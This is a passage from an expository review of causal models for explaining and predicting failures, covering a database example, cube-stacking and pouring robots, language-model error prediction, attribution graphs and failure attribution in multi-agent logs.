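By this standard, the database model without task length is exact as long as nobody changes the length of tasks. Both models give a failure rate of 70% when every schema is made stale and 12.5% when every schema is refreshed. But the simpler model would give an operator the wrong risk for a short task with a stale schema. Beckers and Halpern criticise the definition as too lenient, because a convenient set of probabilities can hide differences that matter. Here the even split between long and short tasks hides the difference. If 90% of tasks were long, 86% of runs with a stale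 schema would fail, and the simpler model would be wrong on average as well. Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions require the two routes to agree in each situation separately. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise calls exact transformation perhaps the weakest notion of abstraction in the literature.

### The size of the error

Few useful summaries are exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the example of El Niño, a climate pattern that scientists conventionally define by an average temperature over a rectangle of the Pacific. A model with a few such categories predicts only approximately what detailed maps of wind and sea temperature would show. To measure the gap, Beckers and colleagues follow the same two routes and record how far apart they end:

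error = the maximum, over all i and u, of d(τ(L(u, i)), H(u′, ω(i)))

Here u is a situation in the detailed model, u′ is the matching situation in the simple one, and d measures distance. If there are several ways to match the situations, the one that gives the smallest error is used. An error of zero means the abstraction is exact.

The same idea works for the database model if d is the difference between the two models' failure probabilities and the situations are the four kinds of run:

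| Kind of run | Share of runs | Full model | Length dropped | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale schema, long task | 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Stale schema, short task | 10% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Current schema, long task | 40% | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Current schema, short task | 40% | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

The largest error is 0.20, and the average, weighted by how often each kind of run occurs, is 0.10. Beckers and colleagues also define an average error, but they calculate it for the intervention that makes it largest. Making every schema stale would raise the average to 0.20, while refreshing every schema would lower it to 0.075. They also measure the probability that the error exceeds some serious size. For the usual mix of runs, the error exceeds 0.1 in one run out of five.

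How much harm the simplification does depends on the decision, so none of these figures measures it. If the alarm threshold is 0.3, both models raise an alarm for every task with a stale schema and for nothing else, so dropping the length changes no alarm. With a threshold of 0.6, the simple model raises a false alarm for every short task with a stale schema, because it puts the risk at 0.70 and the full model puts it at 0.50. This affects 10% of runs. With a threshold of 0.15, the simple model misses every long task with a current schema, which is 40% of runs. Its error for those runs is only 0.075, but the threshold lies between the two models' estimates.

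A different simplification might suit a different decision. Suppose the message gives a risk of 90% for runs with both a stale schema and a long task, and the average risk of 17% for all other runs. The average error is slightly smaller, at about 0.09, but the largest error rises to 0.33. This version gives the right alarms at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.3 it misses short tasks with a stale schema.

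The operator also can't use the simple model to answer questions about what it omits. If nobody can refresh the schema, the operator would want to know that splitting a long task lowers the risk from 90% to 50%, but a model without task length doesn't include that intervention.

Even an intervention that the simple model contains may be ambiguous. Setting a room to 70°F normally means warming it evenly, but overheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the same average. Beckers and colleagues therefore weight each way of carrying out an intervention by how likely it is. "Split the task" is ambiguous too, and the figure of 50% assumes that operators split tasks in the usual way.

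A small error in the detailed model may also become a large one in the summary. Suppose the operator sees only a green light for risks below 0.3 and a red light for the rest. If the model estimates a risk of 0.31 when the right figure is 0.29, the light will be red instead of green. By contrast, if a summary is exact and someone then rounds its figures, the total error is no more than the rounding error.

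The same theory covers explanations of what happens inside an AI model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) says this research aims to find understandable algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network's details. Its framework includes degrees of faithfulness and covers many existing methods, including activation patching. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the practical aim for large language models is approximate abstraction.

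### Whether faithfulness and clarity have to conflict

The argument against giving up faithfulness for simplicity is that readers often can't tell when an explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. An operator who can't check a message against the model is in much the same position. Clear wording then makes matters worse, because people are more likely to act on a false message that they understand.

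Jacovi and Goldberg don't require an explanation to be perfectly faithful, though. An explanation that approximates a model loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They want researchers to establish how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or kind of input, and when that is enough. The message that omits task length would be faithful enough for alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but not at 0.6.

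The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the choice by building models that people can interpret directly, instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. If the operator can see the whole model, the explanation can't misrepresent it. The database model comes close to this ideal, because its four risks fit into a small table that an operator could learn in a few minutes.

Simple models may also lose little accuracy. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) fed the internal representations learned by neural language models to classic methods such as nearest neighbours, which classifies a new text by its most similar training examples. On two tasks, most comparisons with the original networks showed no statistically significant difference, and where there was one, the classic methods sometimes did better. This supports Rudin only in part, because a neural network still determines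 which examples count as similar.

A transparent model can still be too large to understand. Stevens and De Smedt give the example of a logistic regression that weights and sums more than 500 inputs. Su and colleagues describe a trade-off in explaining predictions that rest on many training examples. Showing all the examples may overwhelm the reader, while showing only a few makes the explanation simpler but less faithful. Basing the prediction itself on only a few examples keeps the explanation both simple and faithful, but may make the prediction worse. The few examples shown can even seem to contradict the prediction. If eight of the 15 most similar runs failed but the three closest succeeded, an operator who sees only those three will wonder why the program predicts failure.

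Removing task length from the database model itself, and not just from the message, makes "The risk is 70% because the schema is stale" a perfectly faithful explanation, but the estimate for short tasks is still 20 percentage points too high. The simplification now makes the model less accurate instead of making the message less faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be tested. Some researchers made this claim about attention, the weights that a language model gives to different parts of its input, before later work cast doubt on it.

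*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) reports Miller's distinction between attribution, which finds causes, and explanation, which also selects among them and presents them to a listener. On this view, an operator given a printout of the whole model would still have to construct the explanation, with less time and knowledge than the engineer had. Selecting causes doesn't require saying anything false, because leaving out the length of a task doesn't deny that it matters. But readers draw conclusions from what a message omits. An operator who reads only about the schema may reasonably assume that nothing else needs changing, which is wrong for a long task if the risk limit is 0.1.

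A true, well-chosen statement about a small model should satisfy Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin, and Miller. Their three positions conflict when a decision depends on more conditions than the operator can take in. A message that can show only two different risks can't convey four, and for the database model, any choice of two figures leaves a largest error of at least 0.20.

Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the conflict with US census data. They compared two rules explaining why a model predicted that a 38-year-old farm worker earned no more than $50,000. The rule with more conditions held for 98% of the people it covered, against 95% for the shorter rule. But the longer rule covered only 1,690 people in the test data, compared with 7,438 for the shorter one, so a reader would need more such rules to understand the whole model.

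### Whether causal models remove the conflict

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that causal models can reduce or resolve the conflict between explainability and performance. Highly accurate models often rely on complicated correlations that are hard to follow and may change unpredictably when someone intervenes. A causal model represents how each input influences the outcome, so people can ask what would happen if an input changed. Binkyte and colleagues expect that discarding misleading correlations will make a model easier to explain without making it less accurate.

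Binkyte and colleagues' own evidence on this point is a simulation with artificial data about patients who return to hospital. One of the five methods they compared used the known causal graph to discard inputs such as the type of insurance and the measurement quirks of particular hospitals. It did best on explainability, fairness and privacy. However, they measured explainability as the share of variation in the predictions that came from causally justified inputs, so a method that discards the other inputs is bound to score well. A model with 500 justified inputs could get the highest score, because the measure did not require anyone to understand an explanation. Binkyte and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept, based on a single model chosen to illustrate the argument. They also acknowledge that a mistaken graph can lead to wrong results and that some conflicts may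 be impossible to resolve.

The database example supports part of the claim. Once the operator has checked the schema, the warning adds nothing to the prediction, so the explanation can leave it out. But if nobody has checked the schema or the length of the task, the warning is the only evidence. Without it, every run gets an estimate of 24%, so a program with a threshold of 30% never raises an alarm.

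Binkyte and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty by aiming for accuracy after interventions instead of accuracy on data as they normally occur. An operator needs both, first to notice that a run is in danger and then to choose a remedy. A causal model can provide both if it keeps the warning as a symptom, but this makes the model larger, and someone still has to decide what to include in the message. Causal knowledge helps with that decision by showing which omissions would make the remaining advice false. But an operator can't absorb more information just because the model is causal, and dropping the length from the causal database model still causes an error of 20 percentage points.

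### Layered explanations

One proposed way out is to let readers decide how much detail they want. A layered explanation starts with a sentence or two and opens into further detail on request. For a long task with a stale schema, it might look like this:

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| Opening | This run will probably fail because the schema is stale. Refresh it before starting. |
| On request | The risk is 90% now, 20% after a refresh, 50% if you split the task and 5% if you do both. The warning in the log is only a symptom. |
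| Full detail | The causal graph, its eight probabilities and the number of past runs behind each |

Layering offers Miller's selectivity without permanently withholding anything, but later layers can only add what earlier ones left out. If the opening gave 70% as this run's risk of failure, the next layer would contradict it, and a reader who stopped at the opening would never learn of the mistake. Each layer must therefore be a true summary of the one below. Causal abstraction can be used to check this and calculate the error.

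Layering also depends on readers having time to open the layers and being able to tell when it is worth doing so. Suppose the alarms and the opening sentence don't account for task length and the threshold is 0.6, so that 10% of runs trigger false alarms. If operators check the second layer one time in five, they catch only a fifth of these, and 8% of all runs still lead to unnecessary action. Checking it every time may be impossible, since an operator who receives 60 alarms an hour would spend half the hour reading at thirty seconds per alarm.

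The opening therefore has to be good enough to act on by itself. A program with the full model can check whether an omitted condition would change the decision, and include it only if it would. At an alarm threshold of 0.3, the program would never need to include the length of the task. At 0.6, it would include the length whenever the schema is stale, which adds a few words to the message for one run in five.

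## Engineering tests: robots that predict and explain their failures

If a robot's explanation of a failure names a remedy, engineers can apply that remedy thousands of times in a simulator and count the failures. Maximilian Diehl and Karinne Ramirez-Amaro, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, did this for robots that stack cubes. *Why did I fail?* (2022) explains failures after they happen, and *A causal-based approach to explain, predict and prevent failures in robotic tasks* (2023) extends the method to predicted failures. Their work covers every step from raw data to a sentence for the user, and its results are detailed enough to show how useful the robot's warnings are.

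### Learning the model

The basic task is to place one 5 cm cube on top of another. Four variables describe an attempt: how far the upper cube is from the centre in each of two horizontal directions, how far it falls, and whether it stays on. In each of 40,000 simulated attempts, a program randomly chose the two offsets, up to 3 cm either way, and a drop height between 0.5 and 10 cm. Because these choices were random, no hidden common cause could distort the results the way stone size did in the kidney-stone data.

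Many algorithms for learning causal graphs can't use exact positions as causes of a yes-or-no outcome. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro therefore divided each range into intervals that held about the same number of attempts. They used five intervals for each horizontal direction, each about 1.2 cm wide, and three for height. The algorithm then used statistical tests to find which variables depended on one another, and drew arrows from both horizontal offsets and the height to the outcome. In the 2022 paper, the data also included the colours of the cubes, which the algorithm correctly left unconnected to the outcome.

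The last step was to estimate the probability of success for each of the 75 combinations of intervals (5 × 5 × 3). Each combination had about 530 attempts, and the model's estimate is the share of them that succeeded. The method needs only a record of whether each attempt succeeded. An earlier system that Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro discuss needed training examples labelled with the cause of each failure, which are harder to obtain.

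Statistical tests can't always determine the direction of an arrow in a causal model. In a second task, a robot dropped a ball into a plate, bowl or glass. The algorithm found links among the container's type, height, size and curvature but not their directions, so Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro set those from their own knowledge of the task.

### Searching for the nearest success

Before each stack, the program looks up the predicted chance of success. If it is below a threshold, usually 80%, the program starts a breadth-first search, in which each step moves one variable by one interval. It checks every state one step away from the current one, then every state two steps away, and so on, until it finds a state whose predicted chance of success passes the threshold. The robot then changes only the variables that differ between the two states, aiming for the middle of each new interval.

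The difference between the two states also explains the failure. In the 2022 paper, one cube was 2 cm off-centre and fell from 8 cm, and the model predicted no chance of success. The nearest acceptable state was lower and closer to the centre, with a predicted success of 85%. The explanation was therefore that the robot had stacked the cube too high and too far to the front. This contrastive explanation compares the cube's state with one that has an acceptable level of risk.

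There can be more than one nearest success. Another cube was 1.5 cm too far to the right and fell from 5 cm. Lowering it by one interval or moving it one interval towards the centre would have been enough. Because of the order in which the program tried the variables, it reported only that the cube was too high. An operator whose robot could not reach any lower would have needed to know that the cube was also too far to the right. Counting steps also treats every change as equally easy, although moving an arm by a centimetre is usually easier than finding a bigger bowl.

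The model had given that second cube a 58% chance of success, and it had given one of the ball-dropping failures 73%. A reader who sees only "The cube was too high" won't learn that, by the model's estimate, the same drop would usually have worked.

### Fewer failures

In 40,000 new attempts with one cube, 74% failed without corrections and 1.9% failed with them. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro then simulated stacking three cubes on a base cube, using 800,000 runs to train the model. Without corrections, 81% of the test towers failed. With corrections, 4.3% failed according to the 2023 paper and 20% according to a preprint with the same title (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022). The two versions estimate the probabilities differently, which may explain the improvement. In both versions, a model trained on single stacks and applied to each cube separately cut failures to 18%.

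These figures come from a simulation of falling cubes, with no robot. In the earlier work, two real robots each made 180 stacks, five at each of 36 positions. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro scored the agreement between the model's probabilities and the measured success rates at 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. The two robots' success rates agreed more closely with each other, at 85%. Real stacks began to fail at lower drop heights than simulated ones, so the model overestimated the chance of success for high drops.

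### Failures that appear later

A badly placed cube may stay in place but make the tower fall two cubes later. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested two such cases on a real robot, with three trials before and three after each correction. In the first case, the bottom of three cubes was 2 cm too far to the right. It stayed in place every time, but the tower fell once at the second cube and twice at the third. The tower model traced the problem to the first cube, and all three corrected towers stood.

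The single-stack model had also given that first cube less than a 20% chance of success. This prediction was a false alarm if failure means that the cube falls, but a useful warning if it means that the tower falls. An operator can't judge such a prediction without knowing how far ahead it applies.

In the second case, each of the three cubes was 1 cm too far right and 1 cm too far back. The single-stack model predicted no failure for any of them, but the tower fell at the third cube in all three trials. Only a model that included the earlier stacks could predict the fall.

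The two versions of the paper explain this second tower differently. The preprint names only the first cube as misplaced and gives a predicted success rate of 40% before correction. The 2023 version names the first and third cubes and gives a predicted success rate of 4%. Both versions report that the corrected tower stood in all three trials. If each cube adds to the lean, correcting any of several cubes may be enough, so a successful correction does not show that the explanation identified the only cause, or the main one.

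### What a warning tells the operator

The program treats any predicted success below the threshold as a predicted failure. The papers report how often these predictions were right when nobody acted on them, and from those figures one can work out the chance of failure after a warning:

| Test, with an 80% threshold | Failures without correction | Attempts with a warning | Chance of failure after a warning | Failures with correction |
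|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 74% | 84% | 87% | 1.9% |
| Three cubes, 2022 preprint | 81% | 97.9% | 82% | 20% |
| Three cubes, 2023 paper | 81% | 99.8% | 81% | 4.3% |

With one cube, the model predicted failure for 42% of the stacks that would have succeeded. The chance of failure was 74% across all stacks and only rose to 87% for those with a warning. It dropped to about 4% for those without one, so the absence of a warning was more informative.

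With three cubes, the warnings gave an operator almost no useful information. In the preprint, the chance of failure was 81% overall and 82% after a warning. In the 2023 paper, the model predicted failure for all but about 80 of the 40,000 towers, so the warning was almost always on. From the preprint to the 2023 paper, the corrections improved greatly, but the warnings became even less informative.

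The corrections can succeed anyway because they do little harm when the warning is wrong. Moving a cube to a safer position takes the robot almost no effort, even if the cube would have stayed on. With one cube, the corrections ruined at most about 11% of the good stacks they changed and rescued nearly all the bad ones. By the formula for interrupting an agent, d/(r + d), a correction is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above about 10%. Responding to each warning takes more time and attention from a person.

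It's also unclear how much the causal model contributes to the success of the corrections. A robot that always centred each cube over the one below would presumably avoid most of the failures too, but Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did not compare their method with this rule.

Raising the threshold improved the three-cube corrections but not the warnings. The failure rate after correction fell from 26.8% at a threshold of 60% to 4.3% at 80% and 0.02% at 95%. At every threshold, the model predicted failure for about 99% of towers or more. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro consider these cautious predictions acceptable because an extra correction is better than a fallen tower. That is reasonable for a robot that corrects itself, but an operator would do better with the predicted probability than with a yes-or-no warning.

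All these percentages come from random placements. A working robot aims for the centre and would fail much less often. If it failed 5% of the time, and the single-stack model still caught 99% of failures and flagged 42% of good stacks, only 11% of its warnings would be followed by a failure. That 42% would probably fall too, because more of the good stacks would be close to the centre, but measuring the drop would require a test on the robot's own placements.

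### Short sentences from coarse intervals

Wide intervals make it easy to say that a cube was "too far to the right", but they also result in the same prediction for cubes in quite different places. In the single-stack model, one interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.8 cm right of centre, so a cube 0.7 cm off and a cube 1.7 cm off get the same estimate if they match in the other direction and in height.

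This may be why the same model produces poor warnings and good corrections. Suppose 75% of the positions in one combination of intervals are safe. The model gives every position there a 75% chance of success, which is below the threshold, so every attempt there triggers a warning and three-quarters of the warnings are false. Another combination, in which 85% of positions are safe, passes the threshold. The robot aims for its middle, which is probably safe because the unsafe positions lie towards the outer edge. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro suspect that the number of intervals and the large share of failures in their data both contribute to the false alarms.

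According to the preprint, more intervals would improve the predictions but require more training data. The tower model's six horizontal offsets already form 5,625 combinations. Ten intervals per offset would give a million combinations, more than the number of simulated towers. Even with the existing intervals, one learning algorithm needed at least 200,000 towers to find the graph and another needed 600,000.

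A program could also calculate the risk from the exact position and still report only that the cube was too far to the right.

### An arrow that describes the experiment

The tower model contains an arrow from the success of the second stack to the success of the third. The simulation ended a trial as soon as a cube fell, so the third stack could succeed only if the second had. The explanation "The third stack failed because the second one did" would therefore be faithful to the model, but it would describe a rule of the experiment and give no information about balance or where the robot should put the cubes. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro explain the arrow's origin, and their example explanations mention only positions. An operator who saw the graph without their comment could not tell this arrow from one that represents physics.

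A missing arrow in a causal model can also make its explanations misleading. Drop height affects success in the 2023 single-stack model but not in the tower model. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro attribute this to the tower model's training data, in which low drops were more common and small differences in height had no measurable effect. Explanations from the tower model will therefore never include height as the cause of a failure, even if the robot drops a cube from 9 cm. They would accurately reflect the model, but the model is wrong about high drops.

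### Later systems

Newer systems avoid some of these problems. Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Pouring*, use exact values instead of intervals. Their simulated robot pours from one container into another, and when it spills, the program looks for an alternative in three steps:

1. Find the values of a variable, such as the width of the target container, that would have made spilling less likely with the other conditions held as they were.
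2. Keep those with a predicted risk of spilling below a limit, such as 10%.
3. Choose the one closest to the current value.

The first step applies a probabilistic version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of actual cause. The closest acceptable value usually has a risk just below the limit, whereas the cube-stacking robot leaves some margin by aiming for the middle of an interval. Maldonado and colleagues note that the last step could use cost or availability instead of closeness, which would suit an operator who has only certain containers.

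*Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026) describes a system that explains why a robot's planned movement failed a check made before the robot carried it out. The tests took place in a simulated flat, where a robot moved a carton of milk from a counter to a table. For each rejected plan, the system reports a primary cause, such as where the robot stood at the counter, and recommends a better range of values for it. With a good planning model, the robot succeeded in all 5,000 runs with or without these diagnoses, but the diagnoses reduced the number of failed attempts along the way by 10.3%. With a deliberately degraded planning model, the reduction was 37%.

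The overview of the method defines the "primary cause" as the variable whose current value gives the lowest chance of success, but in the detailed procedure the system picks the variable whose value is least likely under a distribution learned from successful runs. An unusual value may be harmless, so the detailed procedure can pick a variable whose abnormal value made no difference. Unlike the cube-stacking explanations, the reports flag cases where every value lies outside the training data. The system offers no correction in these cases and classes them as a separate kind of failure, so the operator knows that the model has no basis for advice.

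Some systems change the robot's surroundings instead of its movements. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) looks for the smallest set of obstacles sufficient to cause a failure, and leaves to future work the smallest set whose removal would prevent it. An operator who has to clear the path needs the second set, because moving one box won't prevent the crash if another box alone would cause it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) covers both. It reruns a crash in simulation with some obstacles removed and treats the robot's controller as a black box.

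*From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) applies the same theory to the internal components of large neural networks that control robots. It aims to find which component was responsible when, for example, a gripper came too close to a person's hand. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) uses a causal Bayesian network to predict how competent a moving robot will seem to people.

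### Letting the user correct the robot

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that occur when a wheelchair-mounted robot arm is wrong about its surroundings. "Model reconciliation" means finding where the user's picture of the situation differs from the robot's and resolving the difference. The robot's models are a list of objects it knows, a record of what it currently sees and a set of conditions that must be true before each action can work. These conditions link the robot's surroundings to whether an action can work, although the models are not a causal graph learned from data.

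When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the robot's models. It looks for one of four differences: the object is missing from the robot's models, the robot hasn't seen the object in the room, the robot has never learned the action, or the robot's record shows an unmet condition. It may also find that the robot can do the task. If the robot says the microwave is closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the system changes the robot's record. An operator can therefore correct an inaccurate model, although a mistaken user could also introduce an error.

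Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every case about whether the robot had seen an object, and 79% of the cases with an unmet condition. Some of the errors arose in translation, so an explanation could be wrong even when the robot's model was right. For example, the robot's models listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. After the researchers added a dictionary of such terms, accuracy on unmet conditions rose to 92%. One of the researchers graded the answers, as did the same language model that had written them, and the two sets of grades agreed closely.

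### Which explanations met their readers

Diehl expects most users of such robots to be people without expertise in robotics, such as nurses and elderly people at home. But the cube-stacking, pouring and milk-carton experiments measured success and failure, not whether these users understood the explanations. Besch and colleagues propose a user study as future work. Maldonado and colleagues describe an earlier system by Araujo and colleagues for a robot that plays games with autistic children. The robot explains, for instance, that it can't see an object because the object is too high. Observers watched videos and rated how understandable and detailed the explanations were, but such ratings don't show whether anyone could act on the explanations.

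Love ran a stricter test in *Fostering human-robot mutual understanding by explaining the internal beliefs*, using a causal model to explain a robot's choice of whom to approach. People predicted the robot's later choices better when they had read its reasons than when they had read no explanation. The benefit disappeared when the explanation also included what the robot would have done in other circumstances, and Love suspects that the longer messages were too much to take in.

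## Engineering tests on language models: predicting errors and writing explanations

A large language model's errors are harder to explain than a cube's fall, which a few measured distances can explain. The model produces its answers from billions of internal numbers, and its wrong answers often read just like its right ones. Some researchers have built causal models of these computations, or of exchanges between agents in a team, to predict errors or find where they began. Others have used language models to write explanations for operators.

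### Predicting wrong answers from a model's internal workings

The usual warning sign of a wrong answer is a low confidence score, which is the probability the language model gave to the words it produced. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead checked whether the model was still solving the task by the method it uses when it answers correctly. Most of their tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model.

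One task asks whether an item's price lies within a given range. The researchers began with a simple causal model of the solution: check that the price is below the upper limit, check that it is above the lower limit, and answer yes if both are true. They then looked for each check in the network's internal activity. For the upper limit, the search works like this:

1. Give the language model two prompts. In one, the item costs $9 and the range is $2 to $5, so the answer is no. In the other, the item costs $9 and the range is $8 to $12.
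2. Copy part of the internal activity from the second run into the first.
3. See whether the first answer changes to yes. It should if the copied part holds the result of the upper-limit check, because $9 is already above the lower limit of $2.
4. Repeat with many pairs of prompts, and keep the part of the activity that most often changes the answer as the simple model implies.

Huang and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether the answer to a new prompt is right. They copy the same part of the activity from the new run into runs that the model has already answered correctly. If the answers come out as the simple model implies, the network probably carried out the check in its usual way. They also tested value probing, which takes less computation but was generally less accurate. In this method, they train a classifier to read the result of the check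 directly from the activity, and treat an unclear reading as a sign of error.

The researchers also changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The table compares AUROCs for three tasks. The confidence column gives the best of several versions. The probe is a classifier trained to separate right from wrong answers using the model's activity at the end of the prompt.

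| Task | Confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price range, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing which of two names completes a sentence | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Choosing a name, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

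The probe was best on ordinary price questions but not much better than guessing after the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation's performance fell much less, and it was the best method in eight of the ten tests with altered prompts. Its advantage was small on the exam, which covers 57 subjects. For the exam, the researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format and had no causal model of how it solves problems in algebra or law.

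Huang and colleagues found activity in the network's early layers that had a large effect on the answer but did little to predict errors. They think the network computes it easily whether or not the final answer is right. Like the oxygen in the burning barn, this activity is necessary but doesn't distinguish failures from successes.

Counterfactual simulation produces a score that ranks answers, which would have to be converted into a probability before it could predict failures. The tests also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model got only 9% of the price questions wrong after the currency changed. As with the cube-stacking robot, a larger share of alarms are false when failures are rarer. If 80% of alarms were correct in the balanced test, only 28% would be correct at an error rate of 9%. The method also multiplies the computation by the number of copies it makes,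 and it needs access to the network's internals, which companies that sell access to their models rarely give.

Because the method tests each check separately, it could in principle support an explanation such as "the model did not reliably compare the price with the upper limit". An operator might then convert the prices to dollars. Huang and colleagues measured only prediction, so we don't know whether such remedies work.

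### Attribution graphs and what pruning removes

Counterfactual simulation needs a guess about how the network solves the task, whereas attribution graphs start from the network itself. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, builds a replacement model by swapping some of the network's components for more interpretable ones trained to imitate them. For a single prompt, the graph shows how the input words activate internal features, how these features affect one another, and how they lead to the output. "Error nodes" represent activity that the replacement model fails to reproduce.

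The full graph is far too large to read, so researchers prune it. *SCAN* (2026) describes the usual approach. If the matrix A holds the direct effect of each node on each other node, the total effect, including indirect paths, is

total effect = A + A² + A³ + …

The program ranks the nodes by their total effect on the output and keeps the top ones until their effects add up to a chosen share of the whole. If five nodes contribute 50, 25, 15, 6 and 4%, a threshold of 80% keeps the first three. The program then removes any nodes that no longer have outgoing connections.

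*DifFRACT* (2026) measured how much error is added by pruning graphs to make them easier to read. It used graphs of two image-generation models, which may differ from language models in this respect. For one model, the graphs left an average of 25.1% of the activity they were meant to explain unaccounted for before pruning and 27.7% afterwards, so most of the error was there before pruning. The other model's average was about 60%, mainly because the activity was often so weak that a tiny error made a large percentage. *DifFRACT* also switched off causes one at a time in the original models and ranked them by their effect. The median correlation with the graphs' own rankings was 0.64 for one model and 0.57 for the other (1 is perfect agreement), so a reader who relied on a graph's top-ranked cause would sometimes pick the wrong one.

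The pruning threshold can also determine which arrows a reader sees. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the same graph with many settings and scores each arrow by the share of settings in which it survives. An arrow with a score of 1 survives in every setting tried, but it may still reflect a flaw in the replacement model.

Pruned graphs are still too complex for most people to follow, so researchers group related features and give each group a label, such as a topic or a grammatical role. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping, and *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the labelling. If a label is wrong, the explanation is false even when the graph is faithful. Researchers can check labels with the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* by setting a feature to a new value and seeing whether the output changes as expected. The graphs also can't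 explain why the network attended to one part of a prompt and not another, because its attention is held fixed when they are built.

An operator is unlikely to use these graphs during a run. Each covers one output for one prompt, and in *DifFRACT* a graph took an average of 46 minutes to compute for one model and 23 for the other.

### Finding the failed step in a team of agents

When several agents share a task, the causal model can describe their messages instead of their internal activity. The main benchmark for finding the source of a failure is Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed runs. It includes 126 short logs from automatically generated teams and 58 logs of up to 130 steps from a hand-built team. The benchmark attributes each failure to the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Human experts agreed on which agent made that error and at which step, so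 accuracy on the benchmark means agreement with the experts.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called CHIEF. A language model divides the log into subtasks, records each agent's observations, reasoning, actions and results, and draws arrows where one result feeds into another. It then writes a standard of success for each subtask and works backwards to find where the standard was not met. It also checks whether each suspected error came from an earlier step, and drops errors that the agents later corrected.

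| Method (given the task's correct answer) | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Language model reads the whole log once | 50% | 5% | 61% | 13% |
| Repeated replays | 62% | 41% | 56% | 24% |
| CHIEF | 78% | 29% | 77% | 52% |

CHIEF usually found the right agent but named the wrong step in 71% of the long logs. Replaying the runs found the right step more often in those logs, but required processing about eight times as much text. Accuracy at finding the agent can also make a method look better than it is because, as *DCFA* (2026) points out, a small team offers few wrong choices. CHIEF found the right step in 52% of the short logs when it was given the correct answer, which an operator often lacks, and in 46% without it.

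A language model given the causal graph without CHIEF's later checks found the right step in the long logs more often than with no graph (19% against 5%), but it found the right agent less often (38% against 50%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra structure overloaded the model. They also warn that the model can invent arrows in the graph that lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Even a correct arrow may show only that an error could have spread. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that builds its graph from the order of steps, the messages and the data passed between agents. If one agent used another's output, it could have picked up a mistake from that output, but it may have failed for a different reason.

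A causal graph can also mislead operators if its arrows point the wrong way. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reverses every arrow in the flow of data to get what it calls a causal graph. But in the paper's own example, an agent that collects poor data causes the agent that analyses it to fail, so the cause runs in the same direction as the data. Reversing the arrows may help a program search backwards, and accuracy fell by about eight percentage points without the reversal. However, an operator who read the reversed graph as a causal model would wrongly conclude that repairing the analysis would improve the data.

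Ma and colleagues' method found the right step in 36.2% of the short logs and 18.2% of the long ones. It found the right agent in 48.5% of the short logs, while a language model that read the whole log once did so in 54.3%. This contradicts their claim that the method beat every alternative on every measure.

The researchers' most useful test for an operator measured whether the diagnoses could help fix failures as well as locate them. They took 50 failed runs, had a language model rewrite the faulty instruction according to the diagnosis, and restarted each run from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% with no correction. The diagnoses therefore contained useful information, but the test doesn't show that the causal analysis supplied it, because the researchers did not try repairs based on an ordinary language model's diagnosis.

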